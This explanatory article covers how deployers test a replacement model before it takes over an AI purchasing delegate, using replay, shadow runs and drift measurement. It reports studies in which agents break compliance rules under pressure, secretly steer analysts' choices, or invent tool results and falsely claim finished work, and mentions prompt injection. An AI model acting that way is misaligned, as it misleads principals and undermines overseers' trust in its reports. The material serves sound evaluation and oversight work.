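# Testing a New Model Before It Takes Over From a Working AI Delegate

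## What is an AI delegate, and what changes when its model is replaced?

An AI delegate is a software agent authorised to act for a person or an organisation. It may negotiate a price, choose a supplier, pay an invoice or turn down an offer, and its actions commit that person or organisation. It is built on a large language model, a program that learned from very large amounts of text to produce language and, increasingly, to plan and carry out tasks. A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as an email account or a payment system, and lets it use them over many steps without approving each one.

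Much of the vocabulary comes from the way firms let human buyers, brokers and lawyers make commitments for them within limits. The *principal* is the person or organisation the delegate acts for. The *mandate* is the principal's grant of authority, which sets out what the delegate may do, up to what limits, and when it must ask. An *engagement* is one continuing piece of work under a mandate, such as an open negotiation. Engagements can run for months and a mandate can outlast many of them, but the model inside the delegate is often replaced sooner. The company that sells access to the model may withdraw it, or the people running the delegate may prefer another.

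When an AI delegate's model is replaced, the delegate keeps its name, inbox and instructions. Suppliers notice nothing, and the principal may not either. When a human buyer leaves, by contrast, the firm hires a successor, introduces that person to the suppliers and perhaps withholds some signing authority for a while.

### The parts of a delegate

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a triple, A = (M, Σ, P). M is the language model. Σ (sigma) is the external state, which is everything the deployer controls and stores outside the model, including a role description, memories of earlier work and standing rules. The deployer is whoever configures and runs the delegate, and may be the principal or a firm the principal pays. P is the interaction protocol, which covers the task specification, the prompt format and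 how each situation reaches the model. The paper does not list tools separately, but they fit most easily under P because the protocol determines which actions the model can take and in what form.

Replacing the model turns (M, Σ, P) into (M′, Σ, P). The delegate may then behave differently, although many operators expect it to stay the same because everything they wrote is still in place. Kang and colleagues separate three claims that an operator might make: that the model performs well, that the external state improves its performance, and that the agent's behaviour survives the change of model. The first two can be true while the third is false. For example, a new model may negotiate better by any general measure and follow the role description closely, yet accept a term that the old model would have refused. How often such shifts occur has to be measured, and the results differ from one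 pair of models to the next.

Actual migrations rarely follow the formula exactly. When Google replaced one version of its Antigravity agent with another in September 2026, it also changed the built-in tools, so the agent edited files by replacing ranges of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Vendors sometimes also store part of the deployer's text. OpenAI scheduled the reusable prompt objects that customers stored on its platform for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the contents into their own code.

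Kang and colleagues gave every model the same short, hand-written memory, and they point out that this design cannot test state built up through work with one particular model. A delegate some months into its job has that kind of state, in the form of notes the old model wrote for itself in its own shorthand. Swapping M alone is therefore probably the mildest version of what happens in practice.

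### Why the model changes in the middle of the work

A delegate's model is most often replaced because the vendor stops offering it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves, so old models compete with new ones for capacity. Historically, it has deprecated most of its models (announced their retirement) about a year after release. A delegate whose mandate runs longer than that will probably have its model replaced at least once.

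Price is another reason to replace a model. Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon when an introductory offer ended on 30 November 2026, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, which republishes vendors' announcements. The price rose from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A deployer with thin margins might well switch to a cheaper model the same week, with every engagement still open.

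Deployers also replace models to get more capable ones. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and its successor, 3.8 Flash, twenty days later. A deployer who wants the better model has no reason to wait until every negotiation has closed, and a busy delegate may always have at least one open.

Security problems can force the quickest model changes. A model that reads suppliers' documents is open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in the text and the model follows them instead of its own. If a deployer learns that the old model is vulnerable to this and a newer one resists it, keeping the old one for continuity is hard to defend. OpenAI also reserves the right to shorten its notice periods where safety or compliance concerns require it.

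### How much notice vendors give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants and image models. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model. Google Cloud's lifecycle rules for its enterprise platform in spring 2026 set no minimum notice period. Google promised to announce a retirement date once the next stable version was out, and to block new access to the old model one month before that date.

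Recent cases vary a good deal more than the policies suggest.

| Vendor | Model | Notice | End date | Days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | Requests refused |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | Requests refused |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 | Model shut down |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | Requests fail |
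| Google, via Releasebot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 | Requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Google, via Releasebot | Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 | Requests go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 about half of the six months' notice it promises for generally available models, and does not explain why in its list. Gemini 4 Argon will have served for nine weeks, less time than many commercial negotiations take. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its models set their own retirement schedules, so the dates also depend on where the customer bought access.

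The last column of the table matters as much as the number of days. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it return an error and the delegate stops until somebody picks a replacement. When Google reroutes requests, the delegate keeps running on a different model, even if nobody at the company has read the announcement. Aliases, which are names such as "gemini-flash-latest" that point to whichever model the vendor currently prefers, have a similar effect. Google moved that alias to a new model in January 2026 and again in May, so a deployer using it changed models twice without changing any code. An error is safer for a delegate with authority to spend money, because somebody has to choose the new model before the delegate can resume.

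A vendor that gives long notice may still change which replacement it recommends. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but before the notice period ended, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A customer who had promptly started testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still switch to it, but it would no longer be the replacement OpenAI recommended.

The deployer cannot run the old model after it is retired, so any measurement that needs new output from it has to happen before the retirement date. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep access longer by arranging dedicated capacity.

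### An invented example: the purchasing delegate

Suppose a company uses a delegate to buy packaging, spare parts and cleaning services. The mandate allows it to commit up to $20,000 on any one contract, and above that it must ask the head of purchasing. It may never accept an exclusivity clause, which would bind the company to buy something from only one supplier. The delegate has logged 600 decisions. Each entry holds the material it had at the time (the supplier's messages, the quotes and its own notes) and records whether it accepted, made a counter-offer, declined or asked. Four negotiations are open when the model's vendor announces that it will retire the model in 60 days.

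Some rules in this mandate depend on the model more than others. Ordinary software can enforce the $20,000 limit by blocking any larger commitment, whichever model is running, though it may miss a purchase that the delegate has split into two contracts of $12,000. The ban on exclusivity depends on the model recognising an exclusive clause, even when the supplier avoids the word "exclusive" and writes that the buyer "shall obtain all its requirements for cartons from the seller". Most of the delegate's work falls under no rule. If the new model pays $19,000 for what the old one would have got for $16,000, it costs the company $3,000 while staying within the mandate.

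The open negotiations add another difficulty. Suppose the old model told a supplier that the company could be flexible on delivery dates if the price came down. The new model has to work out from the correspondence how firm that offer was, and the supplier will hold the company to it regardless of which model wrote it.

### Why the same model can act differently twice

The two models are harder to compare because each can respond differently to the same input. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw affects everything after it. The purchasing delegate may make a counter-offer if its reasoning happens to start with a supplier's late deliveries, but accept the offer if it starts with the low price. In a live negotiation, the runs diverge further because the supplier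 responds to whichever message it received.

Developers used to reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which concentrates the draw on the likeliest tokens. This never removed all the variation, because small rounding differences in the vendor's hardware can also change which token is chosen when the probabilities are close. Many current models no longer offer the setting. Google deprecated temperature and two related controls in July 2026, and Anthropic removed the same three from the October version of its programming interface, which now returns an error if a request includes them. Deployers using these models can no longer turn the randomness down, so they have to measure it.

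Traditional software testing assumes that the same input gives the same output and that the tester knows what the right output is. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, observes that machine learning systems break both assumptions, so correct behaviour often has to be judged statistically. The *noise floor* is how much the old model's behaviour varies when the deployer reruns it on the same inputs. Suppose the company reruns the old model on its 600 logged situations and 24 decisions come out differently. If the new model then differs from the log on 30, most of that gap could be ordinary variation. If it differs on 90, something besides ordinary variation is contributing. Kang and colleagues use the same idea in their definition of drift, counting a change in behaviour only when it exceeds the variation between two separate runs of the unchanged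 agent.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *regression test* is one that developers repeat after each change to check that what worked before still works. Zhou lists instability under change among six categories of risk for language models in regulated software, partly because a vendor's update can alter a product's behaviour even if the product's own code stays the same. In healthcare and similar fields, a large enough change in behaviour may require the company to reassess the product or notify a regulator.

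One way to apply this idea to a delegate is a *replay*, in which the tester gives the new model the recorded situation of a past decision and compares its choice with the recorded one. The purchasing company could do this 600 times. A *negative flip* is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, such as when the new model accepts an exclusivity clause that the old one refused. Negative flips are worth counting separately because a model can improve on average and still produce them.

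In a *shadow run*, the new model receives live inputs and chooses actions that the system logs but does not carry out. The old model keeps conducting the four negotiations, and the log shows what the new one would have written. A *canary rollout* gives the new model real authority over a small share of the work, such as contracts under $2,000, and widens that share in steps.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, latency and cost before switching. It does not say how similar the outputs should be, and a vendor cannot decide that for a delegate, because the answer depends on what the principal stands to lose.

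Even if the new model agreed with the old one on all 600 decisions, the old delegate's authority might not carry over to it. The head of purchasing might have granted that authority because of a year's experience with one particular model. On the other hand, a loosely worded mandate might cover any model the deployer installs, including a bad one. Before the 60 days run out, the company therefore has to decide whether the new model behaves enough like the old one, and whether the permission it gave the old delegate still holds for a different model.

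## How much does behaviour shift when only the model changes?

No published experiment seems to have replaced the model inside a working commercial delegate and tracked the results. Before running its own tests, the purchasing company therefore has to estimate the likely shift from related tasks: following rules under pressure, answering questions, simulated shopping, and two small markets that Anthropic ran among its own staff.

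### Following rules under pressure

The most direct test comes from Kang and colleagues, who loaded the same persona and memory onto three open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) from different developers: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The persona described an office assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the memory recorded three occasions on which the assistant had resisted pressure to cut a corner.

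The dilemmas came from PACT, a benchmark of compliance decisions in 12 regulated domains. The researchers picked one scenario per domain and ran it with no pressure, with urgency, with a manager's insistence, and with an argument that the rule did not apply. They supplied the rules either alone or with an explicit order to comply, which made 96 items. In each run they asked the model how it would handle a clash between policy and pressure, presented the scenario with several options, and then challenged its choice. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers.

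Each model completed the 96 items five times in each of four conditions, for 5,760 runs in total. The first condition was the agent with its persona and memory. The second was the same agent reloaded in a fresh session, to measure the noise floor. The third was the model without persona or memory, and the fourth was the agent with a note stating that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not.

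After the challenge, Gemma chose a compliant option in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Reloading the same model changed its rate by at most 0.8 points. Switching between Gemma and GLM changed compliance by 3.3 points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, which is within the noise but does not prove that the two models are equivalent.

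Violations rose by 3.3 points, from 2.9% of runs with Gemma to 6.2% with GLM, so a company that made that swap would see about twice as many breaches. The statistics are fragile because Kang and colleagues compared three pairs without correcting for the extra chances of a false alarm. The 95% interval for the 2.5-point difference starts at 0.1, so that result would probably not survive a correction, and the 3.3-point difference would be borderline. The multiple-choice format may also hide differences in how models reach decisions, and the study used only one persona, one benchmark and one judge.

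The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points, which moved it from the least compliant of the three models to the most compliant. They had no significant effect on GLM (−0.2) or DeepSeek (+1.2). A deployer who compared the models without the persona and memory would therefore have ranked them wrongly. The note about unchanged identity and values did not measurably help any of the three.

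Asking a model about its commitment to the rules did not help predict whether it would follow them. The judge rated each opening answer from 1 (no commitment) to 5 (absolute commitment), and every answer in every condition scored at least 4, including those from models with no persona. Those same models then broke the rules in 3% to 6% of runs. If the head of purchasing asks a new model whether it would ever accept an exclusivity clause, it will almost certainly give a firm no, whether or not it would recognise one in a supplier's draft. A more specific question might separate the models better, but Kang and colleagues did not try one.

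### Better on average, worse on particular cases

GLM and DeepSeek each broke the rules in about 6% of runs, but we can't tell from those totals whether they broke them on the same items. This matters to a delegate's principal, because two models with the same score can fail on quite different items.

Researchers studied this problem before language models became agents. In 2021, Yan and colleagues examined it in image recognition, and Xie and colleagues brought the term "negative flip" to language processing. GPT-4 later became a well-known example of a commercial chatbot model changing while people were using it. One study found that the share of its generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites that study as a warning to deployers.

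Average accuracy can hide negative flips because it reflects only the difference between the cases a new model loses and the cases it gains. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured both losses and gains for five updates within families of small open-weight models. Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Its successor, Qwen3, was 2.1 percentage points more accurate, a net gain of about 63 questions. However, Qwen3 got 365 (29.3%) of the questions Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong, while correctly answering about 430 that Qwen2.5 had got wrong.

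That figure probably overstates the danger to a purchasing delegate. The old model missed more than half of the questions, and many of its correct answers may have been near-guesses. On school-level arithmetic problems, where Qwen2.5 was right about nine times in ten, the same update lost only 2.6% of its correct answers. Sheng and Lu also compared a single answer from each model, with randomness turned off, so their counts have no baseline for how often answers change by chance. Still, a deployer could not have learned from the 2.1-point gain that hundreds of answers had gone from right to wrong and hundreds more from wrong to right.

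A new model can also be less stable than the old one on cases that both get right. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, retrained a small text classifier, and its accuracy on one dataset rose from 46% to 73%. They then inserted extra spaces, which should not affect the answer, into 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly. The old version kept its answer 69% of the time and the new one 45%. A text classifier is far simpler than a delegate, but suppliers' emails are full of odd spacing and typing errors, and a test set of tidy examples would miss the problem.

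Average scores can also hide changes in output format. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts by hand through several Claude models, three to five times each. Results for tasks involving database queries and logins stayed fairly stable from one model to the next, but results for tasks that required strictly formatted output did not. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its results in layers of data that nobody had asked for. A person would ignore the wrapping, but a payment system that expects a bare amount might reject the order.

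### Predicting which cases will flip

If a deployer could tell in advance which cases would flip, it could send only those to a person. Sheng and Lu tested a range of signals for predicting flips. Some measured one model's confidence in its answer, and others measured how much the two models' probabilities or internal states differed on the same input. The new model's confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions and simpler arithmetic, while measures of disagreement between the models helped more often on harder mathematics and on code. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

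The signals also weaken in realistic conditions. On the multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence separated flips from non-flips quite well when the researchers looked only at cases they knew the old model had got right (scores of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Without that knowledge, which a deployer usually lacks, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three examples they report, by 1.8 points, because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one had learned to handle.

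The approach has two further problems when the delegate runs on a vendor's model. Most of the signals need access to the model's internal numbers, which commercial vendors generally do not provide. Sending risky cases back to the old model stops working once the vendor retires it.

### Upgrading and downgrading

Whether the new model is stronger or weaker can affect how many of the old model's correct judgements are lost. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied relevance judging, in which a model grades how well a document answers a search query and researchers compare the grade with a human's. They kept the prompts fixed and moved through successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. With a simple prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of judgements, meaning that the old model graded them correctly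 and the new one did not. Downgrading from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8%.

The contrast between upgrades and downgrades follows mostly from arithmetic. The cases a downgrade breaks are the ones the upgrade fixed, so whenever the newer model is more accurate, the downgrade must break more cases than the upgrade did. The gap between the two Llama figures, 15.1 points, matches the difference in the models' accuracy. The contrast still matters to a deployer who moves to a cheaper, weaker model after a price rise, because far more cases will get worse than improve.

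A newer model can be worse at a given job. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under the simple prompt, 28.0% of judgements went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe that figure as a share of the judgements the old model got right, but their accuracy figures only add up if it is a share of all judgements, which would mean the new model lost nearly half of the old one's correct grades. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash under the same prompt lost only 2.3%. Under a more structured prompt, which made the model score each document against a list of questions, the GPT replacement lost 11.5%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. The deployer's instructions therefore influence the size of the shift, and instructions tuned to the old model may suit the new one badly.

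### Notes the old model left behind

These experiments all gave both models the same material, but a new model taking over a working delegate also inherits its predecessor's notes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, write memories and then read their own and each other's. They scripted 48 histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as answers, so that neither model could know them from training.

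| Form of memory | Llama reads its own | Llama reads Qwen's | Qwen reads its own | Qwen reads Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Records with fixed fields | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Free-form notes gained 9.9 points in value or lost 13.3, depending on the direction of the swap, while records with fixed fields (such as "project A, deadline, date") barely changed. Averaged over both directions, the effect on notes was close to zero, and the test that Goyal and Ray had planned in advance, which used this average, found no loss. A company that swaps models in only one direction could still see a loss.

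Most of the damage happened when the model wrote the notes. In an early check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the facts needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% despite being longer. Rewriting notes in the new model's style recovered nothing in a partial trial, and rebuilding them from the notes alone did not restore 90% of normal performance in any of the 48 histories. Rebuilding from the original transcript worked better, but only when Qwen did it. Qwen reached 90% in 34 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76, whereas Llama hit its output limit every time.

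Changes to the search system can do similar harm. Many agents find old material with an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find similar passages. In Goyal and Ray's test, upgrading that model and converting all the stored text raised accuracy by 11.9 points. Converting only half of it raised accuracy by 5.0 points, and the system gave no error message.

The study tested small models on factual questions, and Goyal and Ray designed the fixed fields around the facts in the test. A purchasing delegate could store prices, dates and limits that way. An offer to be flexible on delivery if the price came down is harder to fit into a field. If the old model's note left out the condition, the new model could recover it only from the original email.

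### Taking over halfway through

Giving the new model the full record avoids losing facts but also passes on the old model's habits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through sequences of simulated shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks, passing on everything the previous model had written and done. The new model tended to imitate that record. On the shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one when each worked from its own history. After inheriting the smaller model's history, the larger model did both almost as rarely as the smaller one.

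Weaker models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history, and stronger models did worse after inheriting a weaker one's. Both effects were smaller but still present when Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same successes and failures. Summarising the history made the new model imitate it less, but improved results only when the new model was the stronger one. When the larger Qwen took over from the smaller, a summary raised its average success rate on the remaining tasks from 23.7% to 29.9%. When the smaller took over from the larger, a summary cut the rate from 28.6% to 14.7%, presumably because it removed good examples along with the clutter.

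*The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports a similar finding. When a more expensive model took over from a cheaper one and received its full record, it recovered only 47% of the quality gap between them in the Claude family and 36% in the GPT family. Dropping the cheaper model's record improved the result. A deployer that upgrades during an open negotiation may therefore get less than half of the improvement it is paying for, at least until that negotiation ends.

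Changing the model for even one turn can affect behaviour. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model conduct a conversation and another write only the final reply, for every pairing of nine models. On a test of following accumulated instructions, switching models changed success rates by between −8 and +13 points compared with the final model handling the whole conversation. Of the 72 possible swaps, 18 produced a significant change, where chance alone would produce about four. In a separate test, the models answered questions about a passage that remained in their input. The final model sometimes relied on its predecessor's earlier answers instead of the passage. A delegate might likewise rely on the old model's reading of a contract even when the contract is in its input.

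These results limit what the purchasing company can learn by testing the new model only on fresh cases. It would learn how the model behaves on the next contract, but less about how the model would handle the four negotiations already open.

### Delegates on different models in a market

The closest test to the purchasing delegate is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic recruited 69 employees, Claude interviewed each one about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then haggled over real belongings for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

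People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, and the mean price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same owner and buyer. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

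The participants mostly failed to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, although they had seen the outcomes of all four markets. That group is too small to show that people cannot tell the difference, but the results suggest that a principal's satisfaction is an unreliable way to detect a weaker model, because losing a few dollars on each deal looks much like ordinary luck.

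In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found differences between models in simulated consumer sales, where larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones as both buyers and sellers. Two of the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, closed more deals than average as sellers but at lower profit. A principal who judged a replacement by the number of deals closed could mistake such a model for an improvement.

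None of these markets involved a change of model during a negotiation, and the gap between a company's largest and smallest models is probably wider than the gap between one version and the next. The results do show how much a different model can cost its principal, and how easily the principal may miss the loss.

Having the delegate ask before large commitments may not catch the shift either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experienced data analysts an AI agent that secretly leaned towards one of two defensible options at each decision, chosen by coin flip. The analysts followed its lean on 86% of the analytical choices. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. If the new model favours different suppliers from the old one, the head of purchasing may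 well start approving different suppliers and regard the change as their own judgement.

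## What can replaying past decisions reveal about the new model?

The purchasing company can start testing without risking money by replaying the 600 decisions in its log. The value of the result depends on how faithfully the company restores each situation and whose past decision it treats as the right answer.

### Replaying a decision step by step

Replaying a random sample of past decisions shows how the new model would handle ordinary work, but the sample may contain very few exclusivity clauses, so the company should add every decision that involved a hard rule and every mistake it knows about. Zhou proposes a fixed set of such high-value cases, which the operator reruns whenever the model, prompts, search system or underlying documents change. It makes sense to score the random and hand-picked cases separately, because the failure rate on hard cases is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary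 work.

Next, the tester restores the supplier's messages, the quotes, the delegate's notes, its instructions and any results its tools had returned, all as they stood at that moment. tianpan.co's *The Agent Backfill Problem*, a software practitioner's blog post, warns against rebuilding this material later from live systems. If a supplier has changed its price list since March, for example, the new model would be answering a different question from the one the old model faced. The company also needs a record of which instructions and tools the delegate had at the time, or it may blame the new model for a difference that an edited instruction caused.

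Software can save this material while the delegate works. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that stores the input and output each time an agent calls its model, uses a tool or chooses its next step. Recording added about 23 millionths of a second per step, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

The tester then deletes the old delegate's answer and everything that came after it, because a later email thanking the company for its order or a note in the delegate's memory would reveal the answer. The old model's earlier messages in the same negotiation have to stay, since the supplier was replying to them. Choi and colleagues found that a new model tends to imitate earlier messages like these, so a replay may make the two models look more alike than they would on a contract that the new model handled from the start.

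The new model should answer each situation several times, and so should the old model while the vendor still offers it. If the old model refuses a clause in all five runs and the new one refuses it in three of five, comparing a single run of each has a 60% chance of showing no difference.

The tester compares actions, meaning the tool each model called and the values it supplied. Two counter-offers of $16,000 count as the same even if one email is much politer, while two nearly identical emails offering $16,000 and $19,000 count as different. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) similarly advises industrial plants to accept an updated model if a separate checking program approves its decisions, regardless of how closely its text resembles the old model's. The experiments by Kang and colleagues showed that a model's statements of intent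 are no substitute for comparing its actions.

In one of Chawla and Koul's six test cases, a customer asked to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, and the agent's tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The request and the order contained the same number, so the wording revealed little about the mistake. Chawla and Koul's tests therefore check which tool the agent used, with which values, and whether it refused an action that a safeguard should block. They built the program to test changes to the code around a model, and their experiments simulated the model's answers, so they did not try it on a change of model.

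Their results do show a limit that applies to any replay. They made 192 small changes to the safeguards' code, and the tests caught 51. Another 110 were impossible to catch with those recordings, because each recording contained only one input and the changed code handled it the same way as the original. Likewise, replaying an exclusivity clause tests the new model only on that supplier's wording.

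A replay can also reveal differences in the reasoning behind an action. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "mock replay", in which a new model receives the recorded tool results and the software compares what each model observed, inferred and decided. Suppose both models decline a contract, the old one because of an exclusivity clause and the new one because of the price. Their actions match, but the new model might sign the same contract at a lower price.

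Finally, someone has to judge the disagreements. The judge should see both actions in random order, without knowing which model chose each, and with only the information available at the time. For example, an order was not careless just because the supplier later went bankrupt. It is also worth judging a sample of the agreements, because both models can be wrong in the same way. A language model can do some of this judging cheaply, and Chawla and Koul's program includes one, but they did not measure how reliable it was.

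### Whose decision should the new model match?

A log like the purchasing company's mixes decisions made in different ways. Suppose the delegate decided 520 of the 600 cases alone, the head of purchasing decided 25 personally, and the head approved the delegate's proposal in the other 55.

If the new model agrees with the 520 decisions that the old delegate made alone, it behaves like the old model in those cases, but both could be wrong. If the old model routinely paid 5% too much for cartons, a new model that matches it perfectly will too, and a better negotiator will match it less closely. These cases are still the most useful for spotting a change in behaviour because there are so many of them.

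Agreement with the 25 personal decisions is better evidence that the new model does what the principal wants. But the head usually steps in on large or unusual contracts, so a model that matches the head on $40,000 machinery orders may not do so on $900 orders of cleaning fluid. The head may also have relied on something that never reached the log, such as what a supplier said on the phone, and no model could match those decisions.

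The 55 approvals are weaker evidence of the head's own judgement than the 25 personal decisions. People tend to go along with an agent's hidden lean, as Herdağdelen and colleagues found, so the head might have approved a different supplier just as readily. An approval shows that the head found the proposal tolerable, and if the new model agrees with it, that mostly shows that the new model resembles the old one. If the company counts all 80 cases as the head's own judgement, most of them will actually reflect the old model's. Proposals that the head rejected or edited, such as by turning down a supplier or cutting an order in half, were personal decisions and belong with the 25.

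The company can also replay the old model on the decisions the head made personally, with the head's answer removed. If the old model matches the head on 16 of the 25 and the new one on 20, that is some evidence that the new model's disagreements with the old delegate are improvements, although 25 cases are too few to be sure.

### People don't fully agree with themselves

Even the head's own decisions change over time. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, participants repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

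Park and colleagues needed that figure to judge a set of AI simulations, each of which tried to answer as one participant would. The best simulation that used only a person's interview and survey answers, with no training on other people's answers to the same questions, matched that person's first answers 72.8% of the time. That looks poor against a target of 100% but fairly good against 79.5%. They also reported that picking the most common answer to every question matched 59.3% of the time. A replay needs the same baseline, because if the old delegate made a counter-offer in 60% of its cases, a model that always makes a counter-offer will agree with it 60% of the time.

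Participants were also inconsistent in economic games with real payments. Their second choices differed from their first by an average of 0.21 on the study's scale, while the simulations missed the first choices by 0.27 to 0.29.

A model can score above the retest figure because it can be more consistent than the person it serves. If the head says yes to a yes-or-no decision with probability *p*, two separate answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². When that probability is 79.5%, the head gives the usual answer about 88% of the time, and a model that always gave the usual answer would match 88% of the recorded decisions. If the head is instead certain about most cases and equally likely to say yes or no on the rest, the same model would match only 79.5%. So for a head this inconsistent, a model that knew the head's preferences perfectly would score somewhere between 80% and 88%.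 A score of 98% would be a reason to check whether the recorded answers had leaked into the input.

A head of purchasing is probably more consistent about contracts than survey respondents are about politics and religion. The company can check by asking the head to decide the 25 personal cases again without looking up the earlier answers. If the head remembers those answers, the test will overstate the head's consistency.

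The hard rules still apply in full. For exclusivity clauses, the mandate is the standard, regardless of how often anyone has followed it in the past.

### Disagreements about decisions already carried out

Some of the disagreements will concern money the company has already spent. The blog post on tianpan.co describes a hypothetical team whose old model has been deciding refund requests for ninety days. The new model sorts 4% of them differently, and most of the differences look like improvements. The team now has a list of customers whom the old model may have wrongly refused.

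The post distinguishes between asking what the new model would have done and letting it act on old cases. Asking produces a list and changes nothing. Letting it act could pay a refund twice, or send a customer a second decision about a request they had forgotten. A replay therefore has to run with payments and outgoing messages switched off, and the payment system should be able to recognise and ignore repeated requests.

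A signed contract binds the company whether or not the new model would have signed it, so most disagreements about past contracts need only a note on which model the judge preferred. But if the replay shows that the old model accepted a disguised exclusivity clause, the head of purchasing needs to know at once, because the company may be breaking the contract every time it buys cartons elsewhere. Catching the clause also counts in the new model's favour, even though the disagreement lowers the agreement score.

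The post recommends deciding in advance which kinds of decision the organisation will reopen, including any that people have a legal right to challenge, and naming someone who can approve leaving the rest alone. This is one practitioner's advice, but the timing seems right because it is harder to decide fairly whether to revisit old refusals once everyone can see how many there are and what revisiting them would cost.

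The log does not record how the new model's alternative would have turned out. If the old model accepted $16,000 and the new one would have offered $15,000, nobody knows whether the supplier would have agreed. The judge can therefore assess the new model's choice but not how much it would have saved. The replay also cannot simply continue past that point, because the supplier's recorded replies respond to an offer that the new model never made.

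### The largest test of the method

OpenAI has tested replay on a far larger scale, using ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with one model, deleted the last reply, and had the next model write a new one. Another model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that was not done. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then measured the actual rate once it was in use.

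The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gave them three model changes to forecast. They analyzed the first two changes retrospectively. For the change to GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the results.

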